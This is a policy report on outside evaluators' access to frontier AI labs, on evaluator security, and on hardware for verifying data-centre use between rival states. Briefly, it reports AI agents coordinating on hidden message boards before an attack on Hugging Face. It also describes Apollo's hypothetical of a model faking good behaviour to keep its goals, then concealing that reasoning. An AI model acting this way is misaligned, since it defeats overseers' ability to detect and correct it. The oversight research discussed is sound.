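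The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument fairly well. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Scheming research* reports that Apollo Research had tested Sol for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's system card for Sol is dated 9 July, a day after agents set up the main message board. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents were using similar boards during training from May. An evaluator with access to the training records could have noticed them two months before the attack.

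Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds a more general argument for letting outside testers examine versions of a model saved during training. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it will behave well only to stop the lab from changing its goals. The lab notices and trains it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. The finished model no longer writes anything suspicious, and a tester can't tell whether its goals have changed or it has merely stopped writing about them. A version saved halfway through training would show the tester that there was something to investigate.

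Apollo proposes that evaluators test saved versions of the model, examine the data and exercises the lab trained it on, and review a log of what the lab changed when it saw bad behaviour. A lab could start by running Apollo's tests itself, or by sharing data from an old, less sensitive training run. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards, and nobody yet knows how to test for it reliably, even with full access. Apollo thinks the possibility justifies starting, since evaluators can't develop methods for inspecting training runs they never see.

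Apollo would gain work if labs accepted this proposal, but Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, also wants to place evaluators inside labs on a larger scale.

In September, frontier companies committed to "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's pilots give much less. Transluce can ask for more material as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Many employees could follow a clue from one dataset to the next without asking. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but agrees they fall short of what Altman promised.

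### Leaks, capture and cost

A lab's first objection to giving evaluators employee-level access is that they could leak its secrets. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a detail of an algorithm. Labs can protect bulk data by making evaluators work on the lab's own computers and limiting how fast data can leave them. These measures don't protect short secrets, because an evaluator who learns one at OpenAI still knows it when visiting Google, so labs usually rely on non-disclosure agreements for those.

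Apollo points out that financial auditors see confidential figures and that chip factories make competing customers' designs. Those industries show that outsiders can keep secrets. But Apollo also wants evaluators to spread their expertise across several labs, so a few people would know the most sensitive methods of every leading company.

The opposite worry is capture, in which evaluators come to see things as the lab does. People who spend four months working beside a lab's staff will probably make friends there, and some may hope for a job. A lab can also try to buy the organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so he considers its placement closer to contract work than to independent assessment. Evaluators could rotate staff between labs and bar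 them for a year or two from joining a lab they have assessed, though rotation would make leaks a bigger problem.

A lab might also get public credit for inviting evaluators whose terms of access prevent them from finding much. Apollo has been willing to criticise its own pilot while it is under way, which is some reassurance.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Testing a finished model can delay its release, but Apollo expects evaluators could inspect a training run while it continues. The lab would still have to supply staff time and computing. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during a busy period and used about $67,000 of computing a day. At that rate, a placement of 80 working days would use more than $5 million. Most placements would need less, since METR had to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts in a hurry. A frontier lab can afford either amount,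 but few non-profits can, so evaluators will probably keep depending on free computing from the companies they assess.

### Keeping the lab's secrets safe

A thief who can't break into a frontier lab may instead target a small outside evaluator with access to the lab's unreleased model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this problem. Its report draws on 39 experts and sorts the risks into seven groups. Someone could steal the model, rebuild its abilities elsewhere, tamper with it or get round its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose information by accident, have its login details stolen, or keep access after the job has ended.

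Hurel and colleagues then rate how serious each danger is for six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to working on the lab's computing infrastructure. They assign the defences to the lab, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator can guard its passwords, and the lab can make them expire when the test ends. The ratings are only indicative, but a lab can use them to match its precautions to the kind of access instead of refusing it. Google sponsored the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from Google DeepMind, METR, AVERI and Irregular. The report is therefore a useful guide to what labs and evaluators might agree on, but it is not an independent assessment of either.

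METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a small organisation's precautions. METR gives each unreleased model a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. Staff log in from approved devices, automated systems monitor for signs of a break-in, and METR runs security tests and audits at least once a year. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR lacks access to one model can help a listener work out which model it has.

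Under these rules, METR's staff must also base their public comments about labs on public information, and should avoid saying, for example, that no lab has a model close to doing a certain task. As a result, the people best placed to correct a false claim about AI may not be able to do so.

Such protection might cost roughly $420,000 a year for a team of ten and $460,000 for a team of twenty. This assumes $300,000 for one security engineer, $80,000 for an outside audit and a simulated attack, and $4,000 per person for managed laptops, security keys and monitoring. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years works out at about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, security would take 9 per cent of the smaller team's spending and 5 per cent of the larger team's. Small organisations could reduce this difference in share by sharing an engineer.

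Some tests cost far more. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that he would have to buy information about serious unpublished software flaws to test whether models can exploit them. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten could cost twice his small team's entire security budget, and holding the information would give thieves another reason to break in.

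A budget of this size might keep out ordinary criminals, but not a state that badly wanted the model. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take a third of a lab's budget, and a team of twenty has much less to spend. Such a team does better to hold fewer secrets by doing its most sensitive work on the lab's premises and taking away only the conclusions. But this gives the lab more control. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI may be able to see what they are investigating before they report it.

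### How far the organisation's form helps

A focused research organisation with five years of donated money can publish an unwelcome finding without losing its income. It still depends on the labs if it builds a device that only they can use, because they may decline to install it. A donor can reduce this risk by asking at least one lab, before the project starts, to agree in writing to try the device. The SL5 task force is better placed to secure the labs' cooperation because their engineers already take part in its work.

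A contract engineering firm gets detailed access most easily, because the client wants the product to work and will share the designs the firm needs. But the firm usually has the weakest right to publish. If its engineers notice a serious flaw next to the part they are building, they can tell the client but probably no one else. A firm with many clients outside AI can at least afford to lose a lab's business if the lab ignores the warning.

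Venture money helps a startup pay for security staff and come closer to matching the labs' salaries. It also brings in investors who may want to sell the company, and a lab is an obvious buyer. OpenAI tried to buy Goodfire, which refused, and Promptfoo, which agreed. A public benefit corporation can raise the same kind of money, and its directors can turn down a profitable contract whose terms would prevent honest reporting, if they are willing to give up the revenue.

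No organisational form gives a right of access to a lab. OpenAI's four pilots involved two non-profits, a public benefit corporation and a startup, and OpenAI could have refused any of them. Becoming a charity or a company would not have given Apollo access to more of the training run. Staff who have learned confidential information also still know it, whatever form their organisation takes.

A legal duty on the labs to give evaluators access could change this for every kind of organisation. The European Union has begun to move towards one. Kahn reports that its code of practice for general-purpose AI says labs need to give external evaluators free access to test models that could pose systemic risks. The code does not specify how much access is enough, so a lab might try to comply by giving evaluators only a few days with a nearly finished model.

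## One problem, several forms: checking what an AI data centre is used for

A government can order its own labs, but not a rival country's, to admit evaluators. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check the other's data centres, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its models or its customers' data. Compute verification would let each country check how the other's computers had been used without reading those models or data. A contract engineering firm, a startup, and researchers at a university and a non-profit are working on it.

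Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither country is likely to agree to this unless it can tell whether the other is complying. No such agreement exists yet, so no government is obliged to buy the equipment for checking compliance.

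### How the check would work

The leading design is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the operator and the inspector are both states with the best hackers in the world. Suppose the operator has promised to use a data centre only to answer customers' questions with approved models, and never to train a new one. The check would then have four steps:

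1. Devices called network taps, on the cables between the AI servers and the outside world, compute *hashes* of all the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and does not reveal what the data was. The inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, where computers confirm that the data produces those hashes and then re-run the declared job.
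4. The facility sends out a very short verdict. If the operator had disguised training as a customer's question, the re-run would not produce the recorded answer.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided every check of a false record exposes it. With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1 per cent of the records. An operator who did this two months in a row would escape both audits about once in 400 times. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, though, 0.1 per cent of the work is roughly what 100 chips can do.

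Exact re-runs are hard because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Running an AI model takes billions of additions. If the inspector ignored small differences, the operator could hide messages in them. Cankaya argues that the operator can make exact re-runs possible by recording five things, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Of the five, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

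The taps cover only data centres that the inspector knows about. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent is 15 times the 0.1 per cent share of work in the example, so secret data centres may weaken an agreement more than cheating at known ones.

### How two rivals could trust the equipment

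The operator could make the taps report false hashes, and the inspector could use them to smuggle out the operator's model weights. A chip that both sides trusted would solve both problems, but Cankaya considers one almost impossible to make. Researchers have shown that a chip factory can sabotage a processor by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding a circuit, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

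Cankaya's design therefore lets each side use its own processors and has them share only simple parts such as optical splitters. A basic splitter is a set of glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector's tap sends out. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can tell if the tap has sent anything else. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope, and it has no circuits in which to hide anything.

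A rigged tap could still send hidden signals through the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the pulses into electrical signals, then sends out new light pulses on its own schedule. Another splitter returns a copy of these to the tap, so the inspector can see whether the operator altered the message.

The sealed facility contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. Inside each cluster, a simple control computer sends the job to powerful AI chips that nobody fully trusts. It does not send them the result the operator claimed, so a sabotaged chip cannot pass the check by repeating it.

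This arrangement makes it less important who designs the equipment. A government would not have to trust Amodo or MIRI, because its own engineers could build a tap from published plans.

Both sides would still need guards, cameras and inspections, because an operator could otherwise run a cable around the taps. The operator might also send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep such signals below a few kilobits per second much more easily than they can eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but the operator could send about 20 words a second. Secret research whose results fit in a few pages would therefore be harder to stop than the theft of a model.

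Stronger security can also make verification harder. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute discussed a possible conflict between verification and SL5's requirements for encrypted traffic. A tap on an encrypted cable records hashes of scrambled data. The operator can store the keys and give them to the sealed facility later, but an operator that chose the keys freely could hide messages in them.

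Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that for a $10 billion data centre, taps on the cables leaving the site would cost under $1 million, or less than 0.01 per cent of the total. Taps on the much faster links inside would cost $20–150 million, or 0.2–1.5 per cent. Some of those links are copper, and a glass splitter cannot copy their signals. Tapping them would require help from makers of network switches or signal boosters, and manufacturing could not begin for at least a year. FlexHEG, which seals a checking device in with each AI chip, similarly depends on hardware makers.

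### Who is building what

#### The MIRI and Oxford designs

Cankaya has also worked with researchers at Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere on a more detailed design for checking traffic on the cables that leave a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes the traffic and rewrites parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message. Some of those parts have to be unpredictable or hackers could hijack the connection, so the two sides generate the random numbers jointly, using a method that neither can rig.

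Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. At the illustrative rate of £700 a day each, four engineers would cost £154,000 for three months. Neither MIRI nor the Oxford lab appears to have published a budget for its verification work or said who funds it.

The designs are detailed enough for other engineers to criticise and start building from, but they leave important questions open. Cankaya does not specify how to install the taps securely or supply them with power, and the gateway design assumes somebody else is physically guarding the data centre. A contractor would have to answer these questions before connecting anything, although a researcher can publish a useful design without doing so.

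#### Amodo's pilot

Amodo Design is building a pilot of the whole approach, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot will check re-runs with DiFR, a published statistical method for telling whether an answer came from the declared model even when the re-run does not match exactly. Amodo is also working on hashing, tap design, power measurement and memory wipes. It does not appear to have announced the pilot's funders, budget, staff numbers or results.

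Amodo Design has published results on memory wipes, which would show that an operator is not keeping a secret model in spare memory between declared jobs. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can return them in time only if it stored them. *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take 43 minutes for one server tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, excluding its disks, and could take more than 24 hours with them. If an agreement required monthly wipes, a data centre would lose about 3 per cent of its working time with disks included and 0.1 per cent without.

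Amodo scaled these figures up from tests on smaller equipment, so a real GB200 system could behave differently. It also corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement. The correction is a good sign in a firm whose client work is often confidential, because outsiders can now check the method.

Amodo also lends its test equipment to others. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an H200 draws, made with a chip and sensors that Amodo provided. A single researcher could seldom justify buying and wiring up such a machine, but a hardware firm can use it for its own experiments and share it.

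#### Lucid Computing's test site

Lucid Computing, a startup with a research arm, is developing ways to check where AI chips are and to estimate from their power use how much work they do. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid announced a test site with 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. It has not disclosed the institute's name or the project's funder, budget or staff. Amodo Design describes the site as already operating, but Lucid writes that it is just starting.

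The first system will test claims about where the chips are, which jobs they ran and which model they loaded. A security module will start before the rest of each server, check that nobody has altered the built-in software, and sign the power readings. A special network card will limit and record the flow of data. Another computer will compare this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs.

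Lucid will build and repair the system, while the institute's own specialists try to break it by faking power readings, replacing the built-in software, finding hidden network routes and tampering with the hardware. The specialists will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid first, so that the builder doesn't help choose the test its system has to pass. Before testing begins, the two sides will agree how to publish the results, including any failures.

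One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That is much coarser than a random sample that can detect false records when they make up 0.1 per cent of the total. On 100,000 chips, an operator might hide the work of several thousand within that error, so power readings would need other checks too.

Lucid also relies partly on security features that manufacturers build into their chips, which can sign a statement about which model is running. Cankaya advises against depending on such features between rival states, because neither would trust the other's suppliers. Lucid combines several kinds of evidence so that one faulty component does not ruin the check. Using the chips' security features may also suit a startup, since a regulator or company that already trusts Nvidia could use the system long before any treaty. A non-profit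 doesn't need a customer, so it can design for the hardest case, verification between rival states.

Lucid Computing aims to take important parts of the technology from barely started to tested against attacks within 18 months. It says the result will not be ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one to two years. That seems optimistic if a funded team needs 18 months for two servers, though several teams could work in parallel.

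### Why some parts lag

Amodo has reviewed the engineering work needed for a system of taps and re-runs. *Fides*, an open-source test program, uses this review as its checklist. It counts 17 parts, four of them active, and describes most of the others as "not started" or "not on track". Its grades add up to 18, not 17, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Amodo has an interest in the result because it could win work if funders paid for the missing parts.

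The table lists some of the grades that *Fides* and Lucid Computing report, along with who might pay for each part and what makes it difficult.

| Part | Amodo's grade | Who might pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for checking re-runs | Active | Universities and companies that buy AI services | Differences in rounding |
| Software that makes re-runs identical | Not started | Possibly AI developers | Mostly engineering |
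| Reporting the results | Not on track | No obvious buyer before an agreement | Keeping a record that nobody can secretly alter |
| Security of the re-run servers | Not on track | Governments, and labs for some parts | Even a few leaked bits could matter |
| Proof that the taps are installed correctly | Not on track | No obvious buyer before an agreement | Finding hidden ways around the taps |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track | Governments | Guarding every site against both sides |
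| Attack tests on re-runs | Not started | Governments or donors | Needs a working system to attack |

Some parts of the work may be lagging because nobody is paid to do them. The methods for checking re-runs have advanced most, and they produce papers. They also have a commercial use, because a company that pays for a powerful model may want to know that its supplier is not secretly running a cheaper one. A manual for installing taps in a foreign data centre would not lead to a paper or a sale.

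Several unfinished jobs also look fairly easy, so difficulty alone does not explain why they remain undone. Cankaya lists a traffic-cleaning device built into a programmable chip as a job engineers could start immediately, yet nobody has made one. It seems that nobody has tested whether cheap jammers can drown out an operator's hidden radio signals either, which Cankaya says would take little more than household electronics. Cankaya reported after the workshop that the field was short of talent, funding and people to coordinate it, and called verification an "orphaned problem".

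*Fides* offers a little more evidence. It includes working code for seven of the 11 parts that software could at least partly address, among them a signed log for reporting results. The log is part of a small open-source program, which suggests that building one wouldn't take a national laboratory ten years. However, *Fides* uses simulated data and has no connection to real AI chips, so it shows that a simple version is possible, not that a government could rely on it.

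Even with money, the harder parts would take longer to solve. Amodo already has engineers working on memory wipes, but wiping the disks still takes a day, and its review grades the work "uncertain". The re-run servers are harder still, because they hold model weights and customers' data on equipment that the inspector partly controls. If one cluster deliberately gives a wrong answer, the disagreement can reveal one bit of secret information. The two sides would have to agree how many disagreements to tolerate and how to tell a faulty chip from an attack.

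The nuclear precedent is the strongest evidence that this problem is hard, since governments cared about the nuclear problem and researchers still could not prove that complex electronics were safe. Cankaya's design avoids needing a jointly trusted processor, but someone still has to make the clusters, splitters and guards work together. A large grant might quickly produce a good prototype that two hostile governments still would not accept.

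The order of the work also matters. Attack tests have lagged partly because there was no complete system to attack, and an outside group needs access to a data centre before it can test an installation. Lucid found a research institute willing to install experimental equipment alongside its real work. A donor's money alone cannot secure that permission from a frontier lab, because the lab would risk disrupting its service to customers and exposing its secrets.

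Lack of payment therefore probably explains the delays in reporting and in some of the software, while difficulty explains more of the delay in server security and physical audits. Lucid's project will provide better evidence. If its attackers find mainly ordinary faults that engineers can fix in a few weeks, the lagging parts mostly needed somebody to do the work. If they repeatedly get past the physical protections, more money may not be enough. A failure would be easier to interpret than a success, because a system that survives attacks on two servers in one building could still fail in a much larger data centre.

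### How the groups divide the work

None of the groups appears to have explained publicly why it chose its legal form. Amodo comes closest in its statement of aims. It wants to "make it inevitable that verification mechanisms are built" but does not insist on building the final systems itself. This fits a contract firm, which can build a prototype and hand it over without needing to dominate the market. Lucid has more reason to hope that its own products become part of the final system, though it promises to publish an open design for others to use.

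Each group has mostly taken on the work it is good at. Cankaya publishes designs and lists of unanswered questions, and invites experts to point out mistakes. Amodo has taken up some of those questions, including whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest cables inside a data centre. Lucid is arranging attacks on a working installation. The work still overlaps, since Lucid plans to build its own system for re-running jobs while Amodo builds its pilot.

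They also meet at workshops. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). That is well over twice the attendance of the earlier workshop, but the 2026 meeting covered a wider range of subjects. Astral Codex Ten's author has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology, so donors have begun to take an interest. It is unclear whether those organisations include Amodo or Lucid.

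People in the field disagree about how closely to coordinate. Cankaya wants researchers to commit to a shared design because time is short and clear goals make it easier to hire and raise money. Amodo Design wants many more teams to build different systems because nobody knows which claims a future agreement will need to check. For example, a system that proves a data centre has done no training might be useless for checking what kind of training it did. For now, several small pilots seem a better use of money than one large system, provided they share their results and use compatible records.

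### What a focused research organisation would add

A focused research organisation (FRO) could take on the work that no existing group is responsible for. Its final product might be a complete, tested set of plans for one kind of data centre, including designs for the taps and the sealed facility, an installation manual and a procedure for investigating mismatches. Amodo can build a tap without writing that procedure, and if MIRI proposes one, it doesn't have to check that technicians could follow it in practice. An FRO with one budget and one deadline would have to make the parts work together.

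At the earlier rate of $350,000 per person per year, 15 people would cost about $16 million over three years. That is roughly half of what IFP proposed to spend on a flexHEG prototype, although the servers and a host site might add a good deal to the cost. The team could pay Amodo to build the taps and an independent institute to attack them, while its own staff maintained the specification, tested each new part with the others and published the results.

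The FRO could also do the dull work first, because no customer would be waiting for something else. Its staff could spend six months working out how to power a tap without giving either government a way to send signals through the power cable.

A new organisation would carry risks too. The field has few experienced engineers, so an FRO might recruit most of its staff from Amodo, Lucid and the research groups, leaving the same people doing similar work in a new organisation. It might also choose the wrong design. If negotiators later asked for checks on the content of training data, a team that had spent $16 million on proving that no training took place would have to redo much of its work. Its funder could reduce this risk by first paying for two small pilots and asking governments which claims they would want to check.

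An FRO would still need somewhere to test its system, and it could not decide who may enter a Chinese or American data centre. It would do better to secure a host before hiring a full team, and to involve people with arms inspection experience from the start. It could also close before its system was needed. If the FRO finished in 2030 and the two governments reached an agreement in 2033, data centres would by then have faster cables and different chips. A small permanent team would have to keep updating and attacking the design for those three years, while nobody was using it.
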